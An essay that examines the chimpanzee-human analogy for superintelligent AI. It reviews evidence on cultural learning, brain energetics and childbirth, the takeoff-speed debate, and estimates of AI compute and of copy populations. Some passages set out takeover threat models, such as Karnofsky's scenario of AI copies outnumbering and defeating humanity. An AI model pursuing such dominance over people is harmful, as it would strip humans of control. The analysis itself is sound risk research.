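# Advantages of AI that the chimpanzee–human comparison leaves out

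## The chimpanzee comparison and the differences it leaves out

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated some six to seven million years ago, and the two species remain alike in much of their anatomy and in a fair amount of what their young can work out. In power over the world they are nothing alike. People decide how much forest chimpanzees keep, and chimpanzees decide nothing of the kind about people. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use this gap to argue about what would happen if machines became smarter than humans. The argument usually takes this form:

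1. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived some six to seven million years ago, which is recent by the standards of evolution.
2. In the human lineage the brain grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and its wiring changed.
3. Humans came to control whether chimpanzees survive.
4. A modest difference between minds can therefore produce an enormous difference in power.
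5. AI may come to exceed human intelligence by a margin at least as large. Humans would then depend on AI as chimpanzees now depend on humans.

These steps don't require humans to have descended from chimpanzees, though people often write as if they had. Chimpanzees have had the same six or seven million years to change. It is hard to say how much they changed. *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* describes attempts to reconstruct the common ancestor as speculative because the fossil record of African apes from that period is so sparse.

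The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the conclusion its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that humans dominate because their brains have a few capabilities that other brains lack, and that humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligent machine, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes his argument that minor changes in brain volume and wiring between apes and humans had major consequences, so the far greater changes that machines allow will probably have more profound ones.

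A more careful version appeared a year earlier in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It asks how much a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself. Yudkowsky writes that the fourfold growth in brain size "tells us very little", because most of the differences are almost certainly algorithmic, meaning that they lie in how the brain processes information. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominin (a member of the human lineage after the split), had been enough to make a human, evolution would have got there much sooner, since organ size changes quickly under strong selection. He infers from the fossils that the returns on better minds were not collapsing, because the path to *Homo sapiens* did not require a hundredfold larger brain, and its later stretch did not take ten times as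 long as the earlier one.

Yudkowsky also notes that humans could not use the gains from farming, science or computers to get larger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms, whereas an AI could reinvest its gains in all of these. This difference changes what we can learn about AI from the human case, and Yudkowsky, one of the comparison's main advocates, built his argument on it.

### Brains or accumulated knowledge

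In the numbered argument, human power comes from individual human minds. Yudkowsky himself raises a difficulty with this, asking how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from individuals being smarter and how much from a one-time gain when hominins became able to accumulate knowledge.

The cultural intelligence hypothesis, described in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), attributes distinctively human abilities largely to knowledge learned from others. It holds that humans are distinguished mainly by strong, early-developing skills for learning from other people by copying them, communicating with them and guessing what they intend. Children use these skills to absorb what their group already knows. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

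The cultural hypothesis predicts that at some age, before schooling has had much effect, children are level with apes in dealing with objects and already well ahead in dealing with others. If humans simply had more general intelligence, they should be ahead in both. Herrmann and colleagues tested this by giving 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned space, quantities, and cause and effect. The other six concerned communication, learning from a demonstration, and reading another's gaze or intentions.

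On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of trials right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes 33 to 36%. Among the physical tasks, chimpanzees did better at tracking a reward that changed location, adding quantities, and using a stick to reach something. Children did better at following a reward through a hidden move and at the causal tasks that required a judgement before any action.

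The tie also partly reflects the choice of age. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes *Science* as reporting that the researchers chose children whose physical skills were about the same as those of chimpanzees. A human experimenter also ran every session, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children. The uneven results are still difficult to reconcile with the view that human intelligence is just more of every ability. The study cannot settle why human adults go on to outdo apes with objects as well. Herrmann and colleagues attribute this to culture, but a brain that merely matured later and further could produce the same tie at two and a half.

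Later research complicates this account but does not overturn it. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) reviewed the field and found no single trait, including social learning, that explains human performance by itself. It describes people as "flexible cognitive all-rounders" whose abilities reinforce one another. Still, some of its evidence shows how much of human competence is learned from others. Until they are eight or nine, children who have to make a tool unaided do no better than other flexible tool-using species. One of the tests is to bend a wire into a hook, which a crow has done. Children who watch someone tap a box before raking out a reward will copy the tap even though it serves no purpose, while chimpanzees will not. Adults often have a poor grasp of why even simple tools work.

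If the hypothesis is roughly right, humans rose mainly through cumulative culture, in which knowledge and skill grow over generations because people learn from others and add to what they learned. The dates fit this account. A reader's comment under the blog post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* dates *Homo sapiens* to about 200,000 years ago, farming to about 12,000, the first known city to about 9,000 and writing to perhaps 5,000. The species had no farms, cities or writing for most of its existence, and its stock of knowledge grew far faster than its brains did.

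A small change in individuals can still matter a great deal through its effect on the stock of skills a population builds up. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives an example in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, drawing on work by Lewis and Laland. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The expected number of attempts up to and including the first failure is 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 when *p* is 90% and 20 when *p* is 95%. The increase of five percentage points doubles how long a skill lasts, on average, before someone copies it wrong, and skills that last can serve as the basis for others.

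None of this proves that better cultural learning set off the human rise. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that a trait that sets modern humans apart need not have caused what happened to their ancestors. Chihuahuas, for example, differ strikingly from wolves, but we don't explain the difference by saying that their ancestors were especially loyal and harmless.

### Christiano's reply and Ngo's critique

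Much of the disagreement over the comparison is about speed. "Takeoff" usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and the human case looks like an example of a fast one. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* uses a deliberately crude conversion in which the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the history of AI since 1955, and the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year.

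Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, expects a smoother takeoff, with world output doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" he argues that the chimpanzee case is a poor guide because evolution was not selecting for technological power. An ape's reproductive success depended very little on making tools, doing science or passing on knowledge. Selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even though shared knowledge helps the group. Evolution could therefore go a very long time without making simple changes that would have made apes much better at these things. Once conditions changed and such abilities began to improve reproductive success, they developed quickly.

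*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that designs better and better products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sells millions of units overnight. Firms that build AI, by contrast, want their products to be useful at every stage, and would make a trivial change if it made a product ten times better. On Christiano's account, there should therefore be no large backlog of unused ability.

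Ngo splits the reply into two claims and doubts both. He gives a 50% probability to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that humans will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs. If the claims were independent, the probability that both are true would be 15%. Ngo still finds the reply plausible, but far from fully convincing, and says that he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

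His reasons are more useful than his percentages. He suggests that other animals may lack advanced culture because it is of little use to a species with weaker general and social skills (40%), because selection did not favour it directly (45%), or because it is too complex for them to acquire (15%). Only the lack of direct selection fits Christiano's account well. If culture is of little use until other abilities reach a certain level, the jump comes from the nature of intelligence, and AI might make a similar jump.

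AI researchers have overlooked important approaches before. The field dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*. Ngo suspects that nobody would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it. He adds that engineers no longer design most of what is inside an AI system. They set up an automatic optimisation process that works out the details in ways they understand poorly, and they may aim it at whatever is easiest to measure. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises a similar concern about proxies. It also argues that if evolution, a blind search in small steps, came across a sudden rise in ability, there are probably places where small changes in design produce large gains. A commenter there replies that selection for general intelligence may have begun late, in which case the fast progress that followed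 is little evidence either way.

Yudkowsky partly concedes Christiano's point. In the exchange that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reproduces, he argues that a brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants, but he grants that generality should grow at least somewhat differently when somebody is aiming for it. That seems fair, but even if the reply succeeds completely, it bears mainly on how suddenly AI would gain power, rather than how much power it would end up with. Ngo also notes that Christiano's "continuous" takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream forecast.

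### Differences that cut both ways

A more basic objection is that the comparison rests on a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees are presumably smarter than the leopards and lions they live alongside, yet do not dominate them and are fairly often killed by them. Greater intelligence does not generally let a species dominate the others around it. Something particular happened with humans, and if it was the start of cumulative culture, it may happen only once. Chimpanzees barely accumulate knowledge at all, but humans already do, so an AI that did so faster would differ from humans in degree.

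A language model, the kind of AI that learns from and produces text, starts out with a large part of the written record. It has no equivalent of the roughly 190,000 years that *Homo sapiens* spent without farming. This removes one reason to expect a sudden leap, since AI has the greatest store of culture from the beginning. It also gives AI an advantage, because that culture is what hominins took longest to build.

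Showing that the cases differ does not refute the comparison, because some differences make the human precedent too alarming and others make it too mild. Each needs its own estimate. The differences that favor humans are that people design and train the systems, own the hardware and its power supply, act directly in the physical world, run the institutions, and, as Bostrom puts it, get to make the first move.

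### The advantages on the AI side

Two older surveys list most of the advantages that AI could have and hominins lacked. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) defines an advantage as anything that would let a digital mind gather more ability to achieve its goals than humans have, including allies and resources. Bostrom's chapter on forms of superintelligence lists five hardware advantages and five software advantages. The two lists overlap heavily.

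| Kind of advantage | Sotala | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Faster serial processing; more parallel processing and memory | Speed of the computing elements; speed of internal communication; number of elements; storage; reliability and lifespan |
| Changing the design | Better algorithms; new mental modules; adjustable motivation | Editability; new modules, senses and algorithms |
| Working together | Copying; perfect co-operation; better communication; transfer of skills | Duplicability; shared goals; shared memory |
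| Human handicaps | Limited computation and faulty heuristics; human-centred biases; socially motivated thinking | No separate entry |

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a later restatement from If Anyone Builds It, claims that strong superiority on only one or two such dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. This is a much stronger claim than the lists support, because they describe what physics and software permit but don't estimate how much each item would matter in a contest with several billion people.

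They also predate today's systems. Sotala had in mind uploads (human minds transferred into software) and programs that might read their own design documents. Current AI is neither of these. It is built on *neural networks*, which are very large arithmetical procedures. A network's *weights* are the numbers inside it that hold what it has learned. *Training* sets the weights. A program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. A language model reads text as *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word, and generates its answer one token at a time. *Inference* means running the trained model, and *inference compute* is the computing power this takes.

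Many machines can load the same weights at once, and each running process is a *copy*, or *instance*, of the model. Bostrom's duplicability therefore describes existing systems quite well. But duplicability does not imply the shared memory he describes, in which a billion copies pool their learning every hour, because ordinary inference does not change the weights.

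## Limits on brain size, energy and growing up

A developer who wants to run a larger model, or more copies of one, can rent more computers. Hominins had no equivalent, because each brain had to grow inside a mother, pass through her pelvis, run on whatever food she and later the child could find, and then spend years learning. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, suggest that better brains may help almost any primate, and that species differ in brain size mostly because only some can meet the demands of a larger brain. If so, these demands were the main reason hominin brains stayed small for so long, and AI does not face the same demands.

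### Feeding a large brain

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy at rest, compared with roughly 9% in other primates. A 70-kilogram person uses about 1,700 kilocalories a day at rest, of which the brain uses 340, or 16 watts. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* (Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, 2012) estimates that brains use 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. This gives a higher figure for humans, who have about 86 billion neurons, of 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. The commonly quoted figure of 20 watts lies between the two.

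Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel's question was how long a primate on raw food would have to eat each day to support its brain. They used data on 11 species, from marmosets to gorillas. In their model, a primate that weighs *M* kilograms, has *N* billion neurons and feeds for *H* hours a day breaks even when

$$H \times 25.4\,M^{0.526} = 70\,M^{0.75} + 6N$$

The energy a primate takes in has to cover what its body needs plus what its brain needs. Intake rises with body mass to the power of 0.526, while the body's needs rise with body mass to the power of 0.75. A bigger body's needs therefore grow faster than the food it can gather, and less energy is left for neurons. A primate feeding eight hours a day could support at most 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighed no more than 24 kilograms. A 70-kilogram human needs about 2,210 kilocalories a day and would take in 237 an hour, so it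 would have to eat for more than nine hours a day. Gorillas average just under eight. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that *Homo erectus*, with an estimated 62 billion neurons, probably got past the limit by cooking, which makes food yield more calories.

The model reproduces the feeding hours of baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans quite well, but this is partly because the researchers calculated each species' hourly intake by dividing its estimated needs by its observed feeding hours.

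The claim about cooking is weaker still. Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, object that the intake figures come from animals that live mostly on plants, while early hominins may have eaten more meat and fat. If a hominin could gather 500 kilocalories an hour, their equation gives about six hours of foraging a day for a 70-kilogram body with 100 billion neurons, although they report five. In their survey of archaeological sites, the oldest strong evidence that hominins controlled fire is about 790,000 years old. Some hominin brains had reached twice the size of a chimpanzee's well before that. Isler, quoted by National Geographic, adds that the feeding-hours argument rests mainly on the gorilla, whose leafy diet takes a long time to eat. None of these critics denies that neurons use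 a lot of energy, but they disagree about how hominins obtained it.

An older proposal is that the energy for a larger brain came from elsewhere in the body. According to *Brains and guts in human evolution*, brain tissue needs over 22 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle, yet mammals with relatively large brains don't have faster metabolisms overall. Aiello and Wheeler (1995), in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis*, argued that the gut must have shrunk to compensate. The gut and liver use as much energy as the brain, and the human gut is smaller than expected for a primate of our size.

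Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested the idea on 100 species of mammals, including 23 primates. After controlling for fat-free body mass, they found no tendency for species with larger brains to have smaller guts, or to have less of any other organ that uses a lot of energy. They did find a trade-off between brain size and fat reserves, as Potts (2011) notes in *Big brains explained*. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* treats the study as a refutation. Aiello told Live Science that there is probably no single answer, and that a smaller gut, more body fat and the human way of walking could all have played a part. Her position is reasonable, since a trade-off that does not hold across mammals could still have occurred in one lineage, but the hypothesis can no longer be presented as an example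 of a general rule.

### Getting the brain born

A newborn human's brain is less than 30% of its adult size, compared with about 40% in chimpanzees, and human babies are much more helpless. The zoologist Adolf Portmann estimated that pregnancy would have to last 18 to 21 months for a human baby to be as developed at birth as a chimpanzee. The traditional explanation, called the *obstetrical dilemma*, is that upright walking favoured a narrow pelvis while larger brains required a wide one, so natural selection favoured mothers who gave birth earlier.

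Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (helplessness at birth), reply that human birth does not come early. Human pregnancy lasts 38 to 40 weeks, compared with 32 in chimpanzees, and is 37 days longer than expected for the mother's size. A newborn human's brain is 47% larger than a newborn gorilla's and looks small only in comparison with the adult human brain.

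They also found little evidence that wide hips increase the energy needed to walk. In a study of 15 men and women walking and running, pelvis width did not predict how hard the hip muscles worked. The sample was small, but most earlier studies that measured energy use had also found no difference between men and women. A baby born with 40% of its adult brain size would need a birth canal about three centimetres wider, which is within the range found in women today.

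Dunsworth and colleagues think the mother's metabolism limits how long pregnancy can last. People can usually sustain no more than 2 to 2.5 times their basal metabolic rate, the energy the body uses at complete rest. A pregnant woman reaches twice her basal rate by the sixth month and stays near it. After nine months, the growing fetus would soon need more energy than she can supply.

This leaves the tight fit at birth unexplained. Dunsworth and colleagues offer several possible reasons, among them that recent diets have produced larger babies than the pelvis evolved for. Discover's *Scientists Debate Why Childbirth Is So Brutal* reports a reply from Webb, who thinks the length of pregnancy is irrelevant because human babies have so much neural development left to do. Wells (2012) suggests that the conflict between walking and brain size is either overstated or insufficient to explain deaths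 around birth. The dispute is still open, but in both explanations the mother's body, through either her pelvis or her metabolism, limits how much brain a child can have at birth, so most of the growth has to come later.

### Growing up

After birth, the child's own body has to support the brain. Older estimates, such as those in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, had the brain's share of resting metabolism falling from 87% in newborns to 44% at age five. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) combined existing scans of glucose use and brain volume and found instead that the share rose from about 53% in newborn boys and 60% in newborn girls to about 66% in childhood. That childhood peak is about 43% of all the energy a child needs in a day. Northwestern University's *A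 Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014) adds that a five-year-old's brain uses twice as much glucose as an adult's.

Children's bodies grow most slowly at the age when their brains use the most energy, and growth speeds up again as the brain's demand falls. This timing is consistent with the brain's energy needs delaying the body's growth, but doesn't prove it. Orangutans may follow a similar pattern on a shorter schedule. According to *Development of foraging skills in two orangutan populations*, they learn most of their skills in infancy, and their bodies may then catch up.

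Sotala estimates that humans need close to two or even three decades before they can do productive work, depending on the kind of work. This is a rough figure for modern economies, and he gives no data for it. People presumably reach peak skill later still.

Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), cite an estimate that people learn about 2,000 bits a day about the meanings of words, from birth to adulthood. Over 18 years that comes to roughly 1.6 megabytes, less than many phone photos. Language models need far more text than any child hears, so human learning is slow but not wasteful. But every child has to start from scratch, whereas a developer can train a model once and copy the result.

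### A data centre's power and a brain's

AI hardware doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on the energy an animal can get from food. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives OpenAI's own figures for the electrical power of its computing fleet, most of which it rents. The total rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. At 20 watts per brain, 1.9 gigawatts would be enough to run 95 million human brains.

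This does not mean that OpenAI has the mental capacity of 95 million people, because nobody can reliably convert energy use into ability. A brain may get far more useful thought out of each watt than a chip does, or far less. Sotala collected estimates of the computing power needed to run a human-level mind, and they range from 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second for an efficient program to 10<sup>25</sup> for a detailed simulation of a brain. The ratio also leaves out the energy used by the rest of the body. A resting adult uses about 80 watts in total, which brings 95 million down to about 23 million. In 2025 OpenAI used only about half of its computing to serve its products, and the rest went to research and training.

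The ratio does show how much energy one organisation can bring together when no single body has to supply it. The trend in computing per watt is more informative than the total energy. Epoch AI measures computing hardware in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of computing. By that measure, OpenAI's fleet grew roughly seventeenfold in two years, from about 103,000 to 1.74 million, while its power draw grew nine- to tenfold. Each watt therefore supported nearly twice as much computing as before. Evolution has produced no comparable efficiency gain in neurons. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that a neuron uses about the same amount of energy in rodents and primates, so a lineage needed more food to support more neurons.

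### What a threefold increase buys

The human brain is about three times as large as those of the great apes. Size alone is a poor guide to ability. Elephants and whales have bigger brains than humans but, according to *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*, fewer neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer most closely associated with reasoning. Humans have about 16 billion neurons there. *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (Herculano-Houzel, 2012) reports that the number of neurons rises in proportion to brain mass in humans, as it does in other primates. By that rule, chimpanzees have an estimated 19 to 28 billion neurons in total, so humans have at least three times as many.

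A tripling in brain size may have done a great deal for hominins, and the computing power used for AI has already tripled several times. OpenAI's total computing power tripled about every nine months between 2023 and 2025. If the computing used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, it triples in about eight months. Models have improved considerably over periods of that length, but no single tripling has opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people.

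The two kinds of tripling are not quite the same. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens the model learns from, so tripling both takes nine times the compute. At fivefold growth a year, that takes about 16 months. Weights are also more like synapses, the connections between neurons, than like neurons. Still, 16 months is a short time, and AI has not made a leap of that kind in 16 months either.

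One reply is that more than brain size changed in the human lineage. About three million years separate *Australopithecus afarensis*, with a brain of 375 to 550 cubic centimetres, from *Homo sapiens*, which left plenty of time for wiring to change and culture to grow. If the difference is mostly algorithmic, as Yudkowsky holds, then tripling the hardware without changing the design is not the relevant test.

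Cantlon and Piantadosi accept the part about culture but doubt that evolution added many new mental mechanisms. They argue that humans differ from other primates mainly in *information capacity*, the amount of information per unit of time that a brain can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They say the human prefrontal cortex, often singled out as special, is largely an expanded version of the chimpanzee's, and they see no genetic evidence for circuits devoted to language or to inferring what others think. Other animals can often do simple versions of tasks thought to be uniquely human, but fail as the tasks get longer. In one experiment with a puzzle box, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first one or two stages by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned all three.

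A capacity limit would produce this pattern, but so might weaker motivation or less practice with human apparatus, and the evidence does not rule out either. The capacity theory better explains why crows and their relatives do about as well as monkeys on many tests, since their brains are small but densely packed with neurons.

Brain capacity and culture reinforce each other. A brain that can hold more information learns more words, and words make complicated ideas easier to hold in mind. "Aunt", for instance, saves the listener from working through the family relationships that define it. Chimpanzees trained to use one token for "same" and another for "different" can solve problems that require comparing one relation with another, which untrained chimpanzees usually fail. On this account, three times the neurons could produce much more than three times the ability, because language and accumulated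 knowledge multiply the original gain.

If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, language models have had most of this multiplying effect from the start because they learn from the written record. Further triplings should then bring steadier gains, which would explain the missing leap without implying that larger models will stop improving. Steady gains can also add up to a lot when a tripling takes less than a year.

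### The limits AI has instead

Extra compute brings diminishing returns. Researchers often describe a language model's error in predicting text as a *power law* in compute, so each tripling of compute multiplies the error by the same factor. If the exponent were 0.05, for example, each tripling would cut the error by only about 5%, and halving the error would take about a million times as much compute. However, a small improvement in predicting text can accompany a large improvement in doing useful work.

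Training text is also finite. Developers can add model-generated text, or problems whose answers a program can check, but the stock of human writing will not triple every year to keep pace with the hardware.

Someone also has to make the chips and pay for them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so the growth of their models depends on contracts, factories and investors.

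Electricity may be the hardest of these to keep multiplying. If OpenAI's fleet kept tripling every year, its power use would grow from 1.9 gigawatts to about 154 in four years. Epoch AI equates 1.9 gigawatts with the electricity used by about 1.5 million average American homes, so 154 gigawatts would supply about 120 million, nearly every household in the United States. Growth at the pace of 2023 to 2025 can't last much longer than that unless chips become far more efficient or people build power stations on an enormous scale.

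## Copying a trained mind and the growth of an AI population

Raising a second skilled adult takes as many years as raising the first and about as much food, whereas an AI developer pays most of its costs before the first copy runs.

The computing used to train a language model could run the finished model on about three times as many tokens as the training data contained. Researchers measure computing in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, two to run the model and about four to work out how the weights should change. Running the finished model takes only the two. The computing used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore run it on about 45 trillion. Developing the first copy also takes computing beyond the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's computing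 for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Copying the weights is easy by comparison. Kimi K2.6, the most capable model with public weights in May 2026 by Epoch AI's index, has about a trillion of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts half a byte per weight, which comes to 500 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit connection could send them in about seven minutes.

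A new copy may not even need its own set of weights. To produce a token, a machine has to fetch the weights from memory, and it can use each weight for hundreds of conversations before fetching the next. Each conversation of 8,000 tokens then needs only about 280 megabytes more, for intermediate results. Epoch AI models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that handles *B* requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. In the simplest version, the whole batch takes this many milliseconds:

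$$t(B) = \max(869 + 0.5B,\; 1.5B)$$

The first expression is the time spent moving data, and the second is the time spent calculating. One request takes about 870 milliseconds and 800 take about 1,270, so 800 copies take less than 1.5 times as long as one. Above roughly 870 requests, calculation becomes the bottleneck and each further request slows down all the others. With 25,000 tokens of input, that threshold is about 130 requests. Real racks are slower, and when Epoch AI adjusted a fuller version of the model to fit 111 benchmark runs, its estimate of output fell by more than a third.

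After the first few hundred copies, running more requires more racks, which need chips, power and money. The size of an AI population therefore depends on hardware, and the cost of copying hardly matters. The population can also shrink quickly, because whoever controls the hardware can stop any copy or use the machines for something else.

### Human population growth

Human numbers grow much more slowly because each generation has to grow up before it can have children. Parents are on average roughly 25 to 30 years older than their children in humans, and about 25 years older in chimpanzees. Humans do have one demographic advantage over chimpanzees, in that mothers in forager societies typically have a child every three or four years rather than every five or six.

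For most of prehistory this advantage produced very little growth. Archaeologists estimate that prehistoric forager populations grew by about 0.04% a year over the long run, which doubles a population in about 1,700 years. Some forager groups in the twentieth century grew by 1% a year or more, so prehistoric populations probably also grew faster at times, until famine, disease or violence ended the growth. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, after death rates had fallen faster than birth rates, and is now about 0.85%. Even at the peak rate, doubling would take more than 30 years.

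### How many copies the hardware could run

Holden Karnofsky drew a striking conclusion from the gap between the cost of training and the cost of running in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI might need. He assumed that such a system would take 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP to train and 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second to run. The computing used for training could then run the system for

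$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. By Karnofsky's comparison, that is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The number that could run at once depends on how long training took. If the hardware did all the training in three months, it could run about 1.2 billion copies for the next three months. Karnofsky adds that copies able to do human-level work could earn money to rent more hardware, which could quickly bring the population into the billions.

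The calculation is weak because both inputs were guesses, since nobody had built such a system. A training run of 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP would be nearly 50,000 times as large as that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, based on the estimate cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025).

In October 2025, Epoch AI similarly estimated how many *digital workers* OpenAI could run on hardware that already existed. One digital worker is the amount of running AI that does as much work as one human worker, counting only tasks the AI can do.

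Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, produced in a day. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents available for inference, which at realistic rates of use could perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably uses between 50 and 300 billion of its weights for each token, which takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing the daily FLOP by the FLOP per token gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

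Usage figures give a similar answer. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day. Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, plus another 25% from software that uses the model directly, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get a median of 19 trillion.

The number of tokens in a day of human work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, so eight hours of thought come to about 240,000 tokens. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also used software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. A third method divides OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, instead of counting tokens.

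| Measure of human work | One worker's day | Digital workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | 240,000 tokens | About 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needs for the same software work | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computing power of a brain | About 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | About 100,000 |

Epoch AI used the two token counts to estimate the number of digital workers, with a median of 7 million and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the leading AI companies together have roughly 10,000.

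The answers in the table all describe the same hardware, but they differ by a factor of up to 800 because they count a day's human work differently. The brain-based figure is especially sensitive to its assumptions, since replacing 10<sup>15</sup> with Karnofsky's 10<sup>14</sup> would raise it tenfold. METR's tasks seem the best basis because they allow a comparison between work finished by AI and work finished by people. Epoch AI's median lies near the middle of the range they give. However, they cover only software, and in translation, for instance, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

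*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, used prices instead. On tasks that models could already do, half an hour on an H100 provided about as much work as an hour of an expert's time. Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024, about 4 million H100 equivalents, could then do the work of 8 million people, or just under 1% of the world's knowledge workers. That figure doesn't account for chips running more hours a day than people work. If chips run all day and people work eight hours, each H100 would do the work of six people, compared with about 15 in Epoch AI's estimate. The two estimates are fairly close for calculations this rough, but both rely on METR's tasks, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

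Newer data raise the estimate from 7 million digital workers to nearly 13 million, assuming that half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 ran inference and nothing else changed. Half of that fleet was about 870,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 480,000 in the earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI hardware at only 10 to 15%, so the whole industry's capacity is several times larger.

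The size of an AI population can depend more on the kind of work it does than on the number of chips. The Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that they could generate 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. Long inputs are common when a model works as an *agent*, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, because the record of earlier steps keeps growing. If Kimi K2.6 needed as many tokens as GPT-5 does on METR's tasks, 500 million tokens a second would amount to 5 million to 54 million digital workers.

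### How fast the number could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the AI population could grow 25-fold a year. They get this by multiplying a tenfold yearly gain in inference efficiency by a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the hardware available for inference.

The tenfold gain comes mainly from a comparison of prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a faster model with a better score on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04. The hardware estimate starts from the stock of Nvidia computing power, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and is rounded up slightly to allow for other chips. This figure may now be too low, since Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the world's capacity to run a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year.

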